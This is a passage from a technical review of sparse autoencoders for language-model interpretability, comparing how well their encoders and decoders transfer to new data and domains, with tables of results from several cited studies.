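The comparison with DL-FISTA, which infers codes separately for each sample, also suggests that the encoder transfers worse than the decoder. As the number of features grew, DL-FISTA's dictionary was poor, but its codes got worse by about the same amount on familiar and new combinations. The SAEs had a large and persistent gap between the two. However, DL-FISTA and the SAEs have different dictionaries, so the difference could come from either the encoder or the decoder.

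A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an SAE on three features in two dimensions, with features 1 and 3 never active together, and gave its encoder an extra layer of 256 units. The SAE recovered the codes of the training combinations almost perfectly, but when features 1 and 3 were active together, it assigned every activation to one of the training combinations. Its accuracy on the training combinations means its decoder columns were probably roughly correct, so the encoder seems to have failed to transfer, with the extra layer closing the amortization gap only in the training domain.

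Another appendix describes the encoder as the bottleneck. It compares SAEs with FISTA using either the true dictionary or the one learned by DL-FISTA. This changes both the encoder and the decoder, so the comparison cannot support that claim.

### The same test on better dictionaries

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained SAEs on far more data. They generated a million activations in 768 dimensions, with 3,072 to 12,288 features and an average of 60 present in each activation. If all features are equally common, each occurs about 20,000 times in the smallest setting and about 5,000 times in the largest. In other settings, a few features were common and most were rare.

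They then froze the decoders of ReLU and TopK SAEs and replaced the encoders with 50 rounds of FISTA. The table gives their results for equally common features. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the gap to a perfect MCC of 1 that the FISTA codes close.

| SAE and number of features | Decoder cosine | MCC with encoder | MCC with FISTA | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
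| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 85% |
| ReLU, 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 83% |
| ReLU, 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 26% |
| ReLU, 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1% |
| TopK, 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 62% |
| TopK, 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 15% |
| TopK, 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% |
| TopK, 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0% |

Most of the error came from the encoder when the dictionary was accurate, but almost none did when the dictionary was poor. The worst dictionaries were barely better than a set of 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, in which the best match for a true direction would have a cosine of about 0.14.

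The pattern also held when features had unequal frequencies. Across all 32 dictionaries, FISTA raised the MCC by 0.09 to 0.18 when the decoder cosine was above 0.85, and by less than 0.03 when it was below 0.6. In the ReLU SAEs, FISTA and the encoder activated different numbers of latents, which may account for part of the difference. However, the pattern also appeared in the TopK SAEs, where both activated the same number.

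This experiment tested the amortization gap in a single domain. Choi and colleagues drew the features independently of one another, so the encoder had no regular combinations of features to rely on, and the experiment could not withhold any. The encoder's share of the error could be larger under a compositional shift.

Their results also limit what one can conclude from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments. SAEs can learn thousands of accurate columns, at least when features are independent and training data is plentiful. But the SAEs with 12,288 features did poorly even with a large training set.

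### How the encoder affects the dictionary during training

O'Neill and colleagues' results suggested that a weak encoder can spoil the dictionary during training. Each training step adjusts the decoder's columns to fit the codes the encoder has just computed, so if the encoder activates the wrong latents, the wrong columns move toward the input activation.

Choi and colleagues tested this idea with ConSDL, a method that has no encoder and computes every code with FISTA throughout training. It then recomputes the strengths of the active latents without the sparsity penalty, and discourages latents that are active together from having similar dictionary columns. ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those with 12,288 features, where the SAEs failed. So a large dictionary can be learnable even where running FISTA on a trained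 SAE's dictionary does not help.

Per-sample inference alone was not enough. On activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, a version of ConSDL without the two extra steps left 9,767 of its 12,288 latents permanently inactive. Recomputing the strengths reactivated them all and raised the explained variance from 69 to 92 percent. Thousands of columns were still near-duplicates until the similarity penalty removed them. Choi and colleagues also tried to include DL-FISTA in their comparison but could not get stable results, which fits its poor performance at scale.

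ConSDL requires more computation than a TopK SAE. With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, it took about 10 times as long per token in training and about 22 times as long in use.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also removes the encoder. Its method, BeFOND, estimates the probability that each feature is present and repeatedly lowers the estimates of features whose directions overlap with those of other active features. The paper compares this to working out whether rain or a sprinkler wet a lawn. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely.

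They turned this example into a test with a known dictionary of two columns. They compared BeFOND's iterative estimate with the best possible encoder that reads each feature from a single weighted sum of the activation. On average, the encoder's estimates were 2.5 times as far from the correct probabilities as BeFOND's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers also prove that no such encoder can give the exact probability for a feature whose direction overlaps with another's, unless the two are parallel. This extends the earlier theorem about single-pass encoders but still doesn't cover TopK.

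Inference during training also mattered when the dictionary was unknown. On synthetic data with 16,384 features, Vafaii and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 to increase the overlap between directions. BeFOND's dictionary remained the most accurate of those they compared, and its accuracy declined only modestly. When they switched off the interactions between overlapping latents, BeFOND recovered the dictionary less well as the overlap grew.

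Even with better codes, ordinary gradient descent learns rare features slowly, because a feature's dictionary column gets a useful update only when the feature occurs. In the paper's synthetic data, feature frequencies ranged from 0.05 to 40 percent. According to a theorem in the paper, the slowest part of a dictionary with that range would need at least 800 times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same proportion. BeFOND rescales the updates to compensate.

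### Results on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared methods on real activations, using eight text-classification tasks. On the Gemma-2-2B language model, a classifier given DL-FISTA's codes averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, one given a TopK SAE's codes averaged 94.6 percent, and one given the activations directly averaged 95.6 percent. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, DL-FISTA reached 92.4 percent, and the SAE and the direct classifier both reached 92.2 percent. These differences are small, and the tests are in-distribution because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language features. DL-FISTA also has its own dictionary, so the comparison does not separate the encoder's effect from the decoder's.

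Vafaii and colleagues report larger differences on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 524,288 latents. One benchmark, RAVEL, measures whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. BeFOND scored 0.83 on it, compared with 0.75 for the best SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens and 0.76 for a public Gemma Scope SAE trained on 8 billion tokens.

The comparison also included a second method that uses iterative inference but trains its decoder with a standard optimizer. It scored 0.69, below both SAEs. In classification from a single latent, its accuracy was 75 percent, compared with about 77 for the SAEs and 79 for BeFOND. Replacing the encoder during training therefore does not guarantee a better dictionary, and BeFOND's advantage seems to depend on how it learns its columns as well as on how it computes its codes.

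### Does the encoder matter only when the dictionary is good?

Most of these results fit the claim that the encoder limits how well an SAE recovers features only when its dictionary is accurate. Choi and colleagues' measurements support this directly. It would also explain why Barin-Pacela and colleagues found little benefit from FISTA on most of their SAE dictionaries but a high score on the accurate TopK one. BeFOND has no finished SAE whose encoder could be replaced, so its results are compatible with the claim but don't test it, except in the two-column example, where the dictionary is correct and the outcome depends entirely on inference.

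The accuracy of the decoder's columns is not the only thing that determines how much a better encoder can help. With the best sparsity penalty, FISTA raised the MCC by about 0.15 on ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries with 5,000 features, although their columns were far from the true directions. Choi and colleagues saw no gain nearly that large with such poor dictionaries. The difference may come from the data or from encoders that activated hundreds of latents when only ten features were present.

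The claim that the dictionary is the bottleneck also applies only to SAEs that have finished training. During training, a weak encoder can lead to a poor dictionary, as ConSDL's results suggest. So although the dictionary is the bottleneck for someone using a downloaded SAE, someone about to train one may still do best to change the encoder.

For a downloaded SAE, the frozen-decoder test is hard to interpret without knowing how good the dictionary is, because a small gain can come from either a good encoder or a bad dictionary. Engels and colleagues found a gain of 3 to 5 percent for Gemma Scope SAEs, which could mean that the encoders were already close to optimal. But in Choi and colleagues' synthetic data, FISTA reduced the unexplained variance by about 4 percent on the TopK dictionary with 9,216 features, whose columns were mostly wrong, and the MCC did not improve. On the accurate TopK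 dictionary with 3,072 features, the reduction was 57 percent.

Comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds partially checks whether their dictionaries are accurate. In the synthetic settings, the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with their accuracy. On four vision and language models, TopK dictionaries from different seeds had average cosines of 0.67 to 0.77, so many of their columns depended on the seed. High similarity would be weaker evidence of accuracy than the correlation suggests, because the synthetic features occurred independently. When features occur together, SAEs with different seeds could all learn the same incorrect column that mixes them.

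## What happens when SAEs trained on language models meet new data

Researchers don't know a language model's true features, so they can't compute an MCC for its SAE. Instead, they measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations from new text, what happens when they remove its latents, and how far its weights move when they adapt it. These measures can show that an SAE does worse on new text, but they rarely show whether the encoder or the decoder is responsible.

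### Adapting the decoder and keeping the encoder

Lim and colleagues froze the encoder and changed only the decoder, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis recommends. Their method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), has two steps:

1. Find the directions along which the new activations are largest, and rotate the dictionary into the space those directions span. Of all such rotations, GAE uses the one that keeps the columns closest to the originals.
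2. Refit the columns and the bias by least squares, so that the old encoder's codes reconstruct the new activations as well as possible. Penalties keep the columns near their rotated versions and inside the chosen space.

GAE needs about 2,000 activations from the new domain and no labels. One run took less than three seconds on the two smaller models tested. For all the GPT-2 SAEs, the chosen settings skipped the second step, so the columns only rotated.

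The experiment used TopK SAEs trained on general text for two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. The new data were web text from after each model's training cutoff, financial filings, and HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to make models hallucinate. The table shows how much the language model's prediction loss changed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation. In the fine-tuned SAEs, both the encoder and decoder were trained further on 5 million tokens of the new text.

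| Model | New data | Unadapted | GAE (decoder only) | Fine-tuned (both halves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Newer web text | 0.0185 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| GPT-2 Small | Financial filings | 0.0089 | 0.0037 | 0.0068 |
| GPT-2 Small | HaluEval | 0.0406 | 0.0017 | 0.0218 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Newer web text | 0.0216 | 0.0207 | 0.0216 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Financial filings | 0.0170 | 0.0098 | 0.0131 |
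| Pythia-1.4B | HaluEval | 0.0252 | 0.0163 | 0.0174 |

GAE removed between 4 and 96 percent of the change in loss, and did at least slightly better than fine-tuning every time. This seems to weaken the hypothesis, because the old encoder's codes were good enough once the decoder had changed. But Lim and colleagues did not run the reverse experiment, in which the decoder stays frozen and the encoder adapts, so we can't tell from their results which half had transferred worse.

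An experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the encoder rows at their random starting values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. On layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, two kinds of SAE trained this way explained 48 and 61 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for fully trained ones. Since a decoder can compensate this much for a random encoder, a refit like GAE's can probably also compensate for the milder errors an encoder makes in a new domain.

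### How much the shift hurt the unadapted SAEs

The unadapted SAEs may not have needed much repair. When Lim and colleagues tested them on unseen text from the original training corpus, Pythia-1.4B's loss changed by 0.0246, more than on the newer web text or the filings and about the same as on HaluEval. The comparison is rough because some texts are easier to predict than others, but it gives no sign that the SAEs generally fail under domain shift.

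A second measure looks at individual latents. Lim and colleagues removed the 32 most important latents and recorded how far the model's score for the target token fell, as a share of the fall from removing every latent. They take a higher value to mean that the SAE has identified latents the model really depends on. GAE improved this measure on familiar text too, but the gain was larger on new text:

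| Test data for Pythia-1.4B | Unadapted | GAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training corpus | 1.44 | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| Newer web text | 1.54 | 1.68 | 0.14 |
| Financial filings | 1.69 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| HaluEval | 1.43 | 1.89 | 0.46 |

This is the paper's best evidence that decoders fit new domains worse, since it compares the same adaptation with and without a shift. The comparison has two problems. First, values above 1 mean that removing 32 latents lowered the score more than removing all of them did, so the remaining latents were pushing it down. It is hard to see why a further rise should count as greater faithfulness. Second, Lim and colleagues chose GAE's settings separately for each new data set, partly by monitoring this same measure on held-out prompts.

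The gains were small on the largest model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, with a public SAE of 131,072 latents. On HaluEval, GAE reduced the change in loss from 0.0652 to 0.0602, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.0609. GAE's main advantage was speed, since it took about 30 seconds and fine-tuning took more than five hours.

### A rotated subspace and wrong columns

Lim and colleagues attribute the damage to the faithfulness gap, the mismatch between the leading directions of the new activations and those of the dictionary. But their own measurements suggest that one can infer little about an SAE's columns from this mismatch.

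The comparison used the 64 leading directions of the dictionary and of the activations. The distances between these subspaces convert to an overlap of 26 percent between the dictionary and the training activations for GPT-2 Small, and 23 percent for Pythia-1.4B. On filings and HaluEval, the overlap fell to between 4 and 6 percent. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 8 percent in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 3 percent in Pythia's 2,048.

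So most of the mismatch existed before any domain shift. The GPT-2 dictionary has 24,576 columns in 768 dimensions, so it almost certainly spans the whole space. Its 64 leading directions show where the columns are most concentrated, but they don't limit what the SAE can reconstruct.

An ablation on a GPT-2 transcoder supports this reading. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reconstructs the output of a model component from that component's input. Rotating the dictionary removed the mismatch completely, but faithfulness, measured by removing latents, fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without rotating left most of the mismatch in place but raised faithfulness to 0.85. Doing both raised it to 0.96. The rotation was therefore a useful starting point for the refit, but removing the mismatch was not enough to make the explanation more faithful.

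One test by Lim and colleagues gives some support to the original decoder columns. They used only the original decoder and familiar text to pick latents for nationalities, first names and professions, then measured how strongly these latents promoted matching words on HaluEval prompts. GAE increased the average effect by only 2 to 8 percent, and rotation alone reduced it by 5 to 7 percent. The original columns therefore already produced most of the effect that the adapted ones did.

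Their case study of a prompt that should lead to the word "American" had a seemingly more dramatic result: three latents together favored unrelated words over nationalities before the adaptation, and nationalities afterwards. But the researchers had selected those latents for their effect under the adapted decoder, which biases the comparison toward GAE. The fairer test used only three latents for each kind of word, too few to establish that columns in general transfer.

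### How far fine-tuning moves each half

Fine-tuning on a new domain lets both the encoder and the decoder change, so one might expect whichever fits the new domain worse to change more. If training had fitted the encoder closely to the old data, its rows should change direction a lot during fine-tuning.

When researchers fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on textbooks in a single school or college subject, its reconstructions improved on that subject, but the encoder rows hardly changed. The latents kept firing most strongly on the same passages, so their interpretations stayed the same. The decoder columns changed more than the encoder rows but also stayed similar to the originals. These were informal experiments on one model and a few subjects, but they count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the encoder needs large changes and the decoder needs none.

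A small change in a row can still matter. Suppose the direction of feature 1 has an overlap of 0.1 with each of ten other features, whose own directions are at right angles to one another. A tied encoder row d₁ gives a reading of 0.1 for each of the ten. The row

e₁ = d₁ − 0.1(d₂ + … + d₁₁)

gives 0 for all of them, yet its cosine similarity with d₁ is 0.95. If five of the ten features occur together at strength 1, the readings from the two rows differ by 0.5. With many dimensions and small overlaps, an encoder row can change which features it cancels without turning very far. Similarity between rows also leaves out the biases and thresholds, which can change whether a latent fires without any rotation. Comparing only the strongest activations would miss most such changes, because they affect weak readings first.

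The decoder's larger movement could also come from hedging, even if its old columns were accurate. Fine-tuning on physics textbooks can mix features that often occur together there into one column, so the column that best reconstructs the new domain may be further from the model's own direction than the old column was. The same could happen when GAE refits a decoder.

To find out whether the decoder transfers better than the encoder, one would need to fine-tune each separately, starting from the same SAE, and compare the improvements in the old and new domains. When the two are trained together, how far each one moves depends on the optimizer and the amount of data as well as on how badly it fits the new domain.

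### Features the dictionary lacks

Even an SAE with accurate decoder columns may lack columns for some features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London. An SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 percent of them. An SAE that leaves out some boroughs may still score well on general text, where they rarely come up, but do much worse on London council minutes.

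*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows in synthetic tests that this can happen even when the SAE has enough latents. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and each SAE had 3,200 latents. Some features occurred in about 6 percent of activations, others in only a few per million. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, and almost all of those features were among the most frequent. A new domain in which some of the rare features are common would reveal missing features that the reconstruction score on the original data did not.

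Per-sample inference cannot make up for a feature missing from the dictionary. A dictionary with more columns than dimensions can usually reconstruct any direction if the code uses enough columns, but a sparse code uses only a few. Suppose a dictionary has 73,728 columns in 2,304 dimensions, like those the same paper trained on Gemma-2-2B, and the missing feature's direction is unrelated to all of them. The closest column would have a cosine of about 0.09 with that direction, and using it would remove less than 1 percent of the squared error. Picking 60 columns one after another would still leave roughly 60 percent of the error. In practice, missing features often resemble ones that have columns, as a rare disease resembles other diseases. The error would then usually be smaller, but the code would represent the similar features instead of the missing one.

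Training a new SAE on the domain is the simplest remedy. *Resurrecting the Salmon* tested this with JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, trained on 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). At the same number of active latents, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance on medical text than the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on billions of tokens of general text. They also recovered more of the language model's loss.

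The examples in the paper suggest that the medical SAEs' latents were more relevant to medicine than Gemma Scope's. Some responded to infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the inner ear, or loss of taste, while Gemma Scope latents active on the same kind of text responded to words such as "often", "get" and "overall". Both kinds were easy to interpret, since descriptions of them predicted their activity with F1 scores above 0.9.

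Part of the gain may have come from the format of the data. All the questions had a similar layout, which an SAE trained on them could learn along with medical features. The SAEs also trained on 49 million tokens, so if they went through the data only once, few unseen questions were left for testing.

The paper also reports how much of each SAE's error a linear map could predict from the activation, the method Engels and colleagues used to look for missing features. The medical SAEs left less linearly predictable error than Gemma Scope did, which fits the idea that Gemma Scope lacked decoder columns for medical features. But when an encoder fails to activate an existing column, that column's direction also remains in the error, and a linear map may be able to predict it. Because the medical SAEs had new encoders as well as new decoders, the comparison cannot distinguish missing columns from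 columns the encoder failed to activate.

Training from scratch doesn't always help. Lim and colleagues retrained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens from each new data set. In three of the six cases in the first table, the new SAE changed the language model's loss more than the old one did. On financial filings, for example, retraining reduced the change in loss from 0.0089 to 0.0065 for GPT-2 Small but increased it from 0.0170 to 0.0261 for Pythia-1.4B. An SAE trained only on the new domain can learn that domain's special features, but it also has to relearn the general ones.

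### Adding latents to an old SAE

Another option is to keep the old SAE unchanged and train a second one on the part of each new activation that the first fails to reconstruct. The sum of the two outputs is the new reconstruction. Lim and colleagues tested SAEBoost, a method of this kind. On Pythia-1.4B, it removed 2 percent of the change in loss on newer web text, 11 percent on filings and 34 percent on HaluEval. On GPT-2 Small, it removed 35 percent on newer web text but increased the change in loss by about 10 percent on filings and HaluEval. It worked better for GPT-2 transcoders, where it removed 37 to 64 percent.

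These gains show that extra latents can help, but they don't show that the old dictionary lacked features. If the old encoder misses a feature that already has a decoder column, the feature's direction stays in the residual, and the second SAE can learn it again. Comparing the new columns with the old ones would help separate the two cases, since near-duplicates would suggest that the encoder missed existing features, and new directions that the dictionary lacked columns for them. In the textbook experiments on Gemma 2B, latents trained on the residual were less similar to the old ones than latents trained from scratch on the same subject were. This favors missing columns, at least for school and college subjects.

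Lim and colleagues also tested TERM, a training method meant to learn rare features before the domain changes. It uses only the original data but gives more weight to unusual activations. For their TopK SAEs, it removed at most 2 percent of the change in loss, and in three of the six cases it made the change larger. Giving rare examples more weight cannot help an SAE learn features that the original data hardly contain.

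Coverage can also be a problem when the model itself changes. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites a case in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text lacked latents for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. A new encoder could not fix this, because the latents were missing from the dictionary. When an SAE is moved from a base model to its chat version, a good reconstruction score suggests that the encoder and decoder still work together, but a bad score could come from missing decoder columns, rotated feature directions or an encoder with the wrong thresholds.

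### Columns that change from one training run to the next

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different decoder columns, as Choi and colleagues found, so a difference between the dictionaries of SAEs trained on two domains doesn't by itself show that decoder directions fail to carry over. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the decoder columns one-to-one and counted two matched columns as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

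Pythia, the language model used, was not trained to follow instructions, so instruction data sets served as unfamiliar text. The familiar text was passages that Pythia had generated from an empty prompt. The table shows the share of columns that two seeds had in common.

| Training text | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71% | 22% |
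| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN instructions | 61% | 13% |

Unfamiliar text made the columns less reproducible on the larger model, but on the smaller model only FLAN made a clear difference. Self-generated text also had no consistent advantage over ordinary web text on the five other models tested, so the effect seems to depend on how unusual the text is for the model.

For domain shift, the low overlap between seeds matters more than how it varies with the training text. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs trained on the same text from different seeds shared only about 9 to 11 percent of their columns, whichever text was used. So if an SAE trained on web text and one trained on medical text shared 10 percent of their columns, that would not be evidence that the domain had changed the directions. A comparison between domains needs either pairs of seeds within each domain as a baseline or SAEs that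 start from the same trained weights.

These results are also a reason to be cautious about reusing a decoder, because decoder columns that depend this heavily on the random seed are unlikely to closely match the directions the model uses.

Cho and colleagues propose training SAEs on text the language model generates itself, so that they depend less on an outside data set. In their tests on five collections of text, SAEs trained on web data varied more in quality across collections than SAEs trained on self-generated text. Lim and colleagues got less encouraging results when they retrained TopK SAEs this way. In four of six cases, the retrained SAE changed the language model's loss more than the original SAE did. Both groups changed the encoder and decoder together.

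### What good scores say about a reused decoder

The random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* show why interpretable latents are not enough to conclude that an old decoder's directions are features the model uses in medicine, even if the latents come from a new encoder trained for that decoder on medical text.

The baselines are SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder stays at or near random values while the other trains as usual. The table gives average results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Classification uses the single most relevant latent for each concept, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score comes from the RAVEL benchmark.

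| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Classification accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also tested interpretability with a language model's descriptions of 200 latents, much as O'Neill and colleagues did. The SAE with its decoder kept near random scored 0.88 for accuracy, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

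No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure. The paper's headline claim that the baselines match them relies on scores from different baselines. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for trained SAEs; 0.69 against 0.72 on classification, using the fully random decoder; and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, using the decoder that could move a little. Across the models, layers and kinds of SAE tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

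The decoder kept near its random start can still partly align with true features. A column that keeps the required cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction r can be 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is a true feature direction at right angles to r. Its cosine with f is then 0.6, compared with about 0.09 by chance. The paper argues that these columns are extremely unlikely to line up with a given feature. This is true of a near-perfect match, but a partial match is still possible and could be useful.

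A stricter limit reduces this problem but does not remove it. When each column must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random starting direction, a column that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with that feature. The editing score under this limit was still 0.68, compared with 0.56 when the random columns were frozen. Small learned changes to random directions therefore seem to account for much of the trained SAE's success at editing.

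The SAE with a completely fixed decoder is the cleaner control. It came close to the trained SAE on classification but did much worse on reconstruction and editing. One likely reason is that classification uses only the codes, and a trained encoder can make a latent fire on coherent groups of text wherever its decoder column points. For the same reason, interpretability scores based on when a latent fires don't measure whether its decoder direction is right. Editing writes the decoder columns back into the model, so wrong directions directly affect the result.

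Even editing isn't always a sensitive test. On layer 19 of the same model, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the fixed random decoder 0.49, so the test barely distinguished a trained decoder from a random one. Someone reusing a decoder in a new domain can check for this by running the same test on a random decoder of the same size, with an encoder trained the same way. If the reused decoder does no better than the random one, its score isn't evidence that its directions have transferred.

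## Detecting features in a new domain

To detect a feature, a user runs an activation through the encoder and checks whether the matching latent fires. This doesn't use the decoder's columns, so if the encoder transfers worse than the decoder, detection should degrade first. Detectors do often get worse on new data, but the encoder is only one possible cause. The user also has to pick a latent and often trains a classifier on the codes, and either the choice or the classifier may transfer poorly.

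### From activation to verdict

A detector works in four steps, and a domain shift can cause errors at each one.

| Step | What a domain shift can do | Resulting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the decoder's bias | The mean activation moves by δ, which adds the inner product of δ and the encoder row to every reading | False alarms if this amount is positive, misses if it is negative |
| Take the inner product with the encoder row | New features or combinations cause interference that the row does not cancel | False alarms from positive interference, misses from negative interference |
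| Apply the threshold | The feature is weaker, or the interference stronger, than in training | Misses if the feature falls below the threshold, false alarms if interference rises above it |
| Apply a classifier | Latents that accompanied the concept in training no longer do | Misses where those latents are silent, false alarms where they fire without the concept |

The encoder depends most on its training data in the inner product, because the best encoder row depends on which features were common in that data. Absorption also causes misses at this step, as when the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". In a TopK SAE, a feature can be left out of the top k when many others are strongly active, and a latent can fire on interference alone when fewer than k features are present.

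Suppose a latent's reading is 1.5 when its feature is present and 0.5 when it is absent, and its JumpReLU threshold is 1. If a change in the mean lowers every reading by 0.6, the readings become 0.9 and −0.1, and the latent never fires. If the change raises them by 0.6, they become 2.1 and 1.1, and the latent always fires. A classifier with a new cut-off can still separate the two cases after the upward shift, but not after the downward shift, because the JumpReLU has set both readings to zero.

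The choice of measure also affects which errors are visible. Accuracy falls when the old cut-off no longer fits. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it can stay perfect while accuracy drops sharply.

### When the encoder's bias takes over

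The clearest case of encoder failure involves an unusual input, a steering vector. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied one that makes a language model more corrigible, or willing to accept correction. They took 340 pairs of prompts, one with a corrigible answer and one without, and averaged the difference between the two activations. They then ran the resulting vector through a Gemma Scope encoder for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features. The table lists the five strongest latents for each.

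| Latent | Strength for the steering vector | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | Not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | Not in the top five | 11.84 |

The two codes are nearly the same, so they reflect the encoder's bias and contain almost no information about corrigibility. Ordinary activations share a large average component, which contributes a roughly constant amount to each latent's pre-activation, whatever the text. Training sets the encoder's bias to cancel that contribution. For latent 4888, the bias is about 86, and the average component lowers the pre-activation by a similar amount. Subtracting one activation from another removes the average component, but the encoder still adds the bias. Scaling the steering vector up to the length of an ordinary activation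 doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the missing component.

A badly chosen latent or a faulty classifier can't explain this result, because the zero vector contains nothing to detect and the test used no classifier. The case is extreme, since text from a new domain keeps most of the average component, but smaller changes could still matter. If the part that latent 4888 reads shrank by 10 percent, its reading would rise by about 9, which is close to the strength of the fifth latent in each code.

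Per-sample inference on the same decoder avoids the problem because it has no encoder bias. For the zero vector, the code that minimizes ½‖Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ is all zeros, which is correct. The method also requires leaving out the decoder's bias, since the subtraction has already removed it. Mayne and colleagues likewise argue that methods of this kind solve the problem, but did not test them.

They also found that the encoder cannot represent negative strengths, a problem that per-sample inference does not solve by itself. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2 percent fired more strongly on the prompts without corrigibility, so their strengths in the steering vector should be negative, but the encoder sets them to zero. A negative strength can also activate the wrong latent. For example, latent 14004 fired strongly on the prompts without corrigibility, and latent 3517 rarely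 fired on either kind. The encoder still activated latent 3517 on the steering vector, because the two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82 and subtracting the direction of 14004 resembles adding that of 3517.

The usual form of per-sample inference can make the same mistake, because it doesn't allow negative strengths either. If the vector were exactly the reverse of latent 14004's direction, a strength of 0.82 on latent 3517 would account for 67 percent of its squared length. A solver that allows negative strengths could put −1 on latent 14004 and account for all of it, but it would also have more ways to reconstruct any vector, which makes the correct code harder to identify. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding both activations in each pair and subtracting the codes. This keeps the encoder's inputs normal and allows negative values, but it combines the errors of two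 encodings.

### Picking the wrong latent

A latent can also fail in a new domain because it never represented the concept the user intended. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layers 20 and 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model.

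They chose the latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which some questions have an answer in the accompanying passage and others do not. For each latent, they fitted a slope and an intercept that predict answerability from its reading at the last token, and kept the latents that predicted best. They then tested these latents on four other data sets:

- IDK has 484 questions in the style of SQuAD.
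- BoolQ has 2,000 yes-or-no questions about passages.
- Equations has 2,000 synthetic problems, some with an undefined variable.
- Celebrity has 600 questions about the age of either a well-known actor or a person with a made-up name.

On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80 percent accurate, compared with about 90 percent for linear probes trained directly on the activations. Results on the other data sets varied widely. In layer 31, several latents did well on the equations and a few matched the probe on IDK. A few also did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on BoolQ. In layer 20, only one of the chosen latents did better than guessing on the celebrity questions.

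When Heindrich and colleagues used the same encoder but chose latents separately for each data set, they always found one with an accuracy above 80 percent. This is unlikely to be luck, since the best of 131,000 unrelated latents would reach only about 60 percent on 600 examples. Useful latents therefore existed in every domain, and choosing on SQuAD missed some of them, so the earlier failures don't show that the encoder stopped working.

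Those latents may not represent answerability either. A latent that responds to famous people would do well on the celebrity questions, and one that responds to undefined variables would do well on the equations. If the model has no single feature for answerability, no encoder can detect answerability with one latent. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but did no better than the best single latent on the other data sets.

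The main results use latent values measured before the threshold is applied, so the threshold is not the main cause of the failures. When the values were measured after the threshold, fewer latents were useful, but some still did well on new data.

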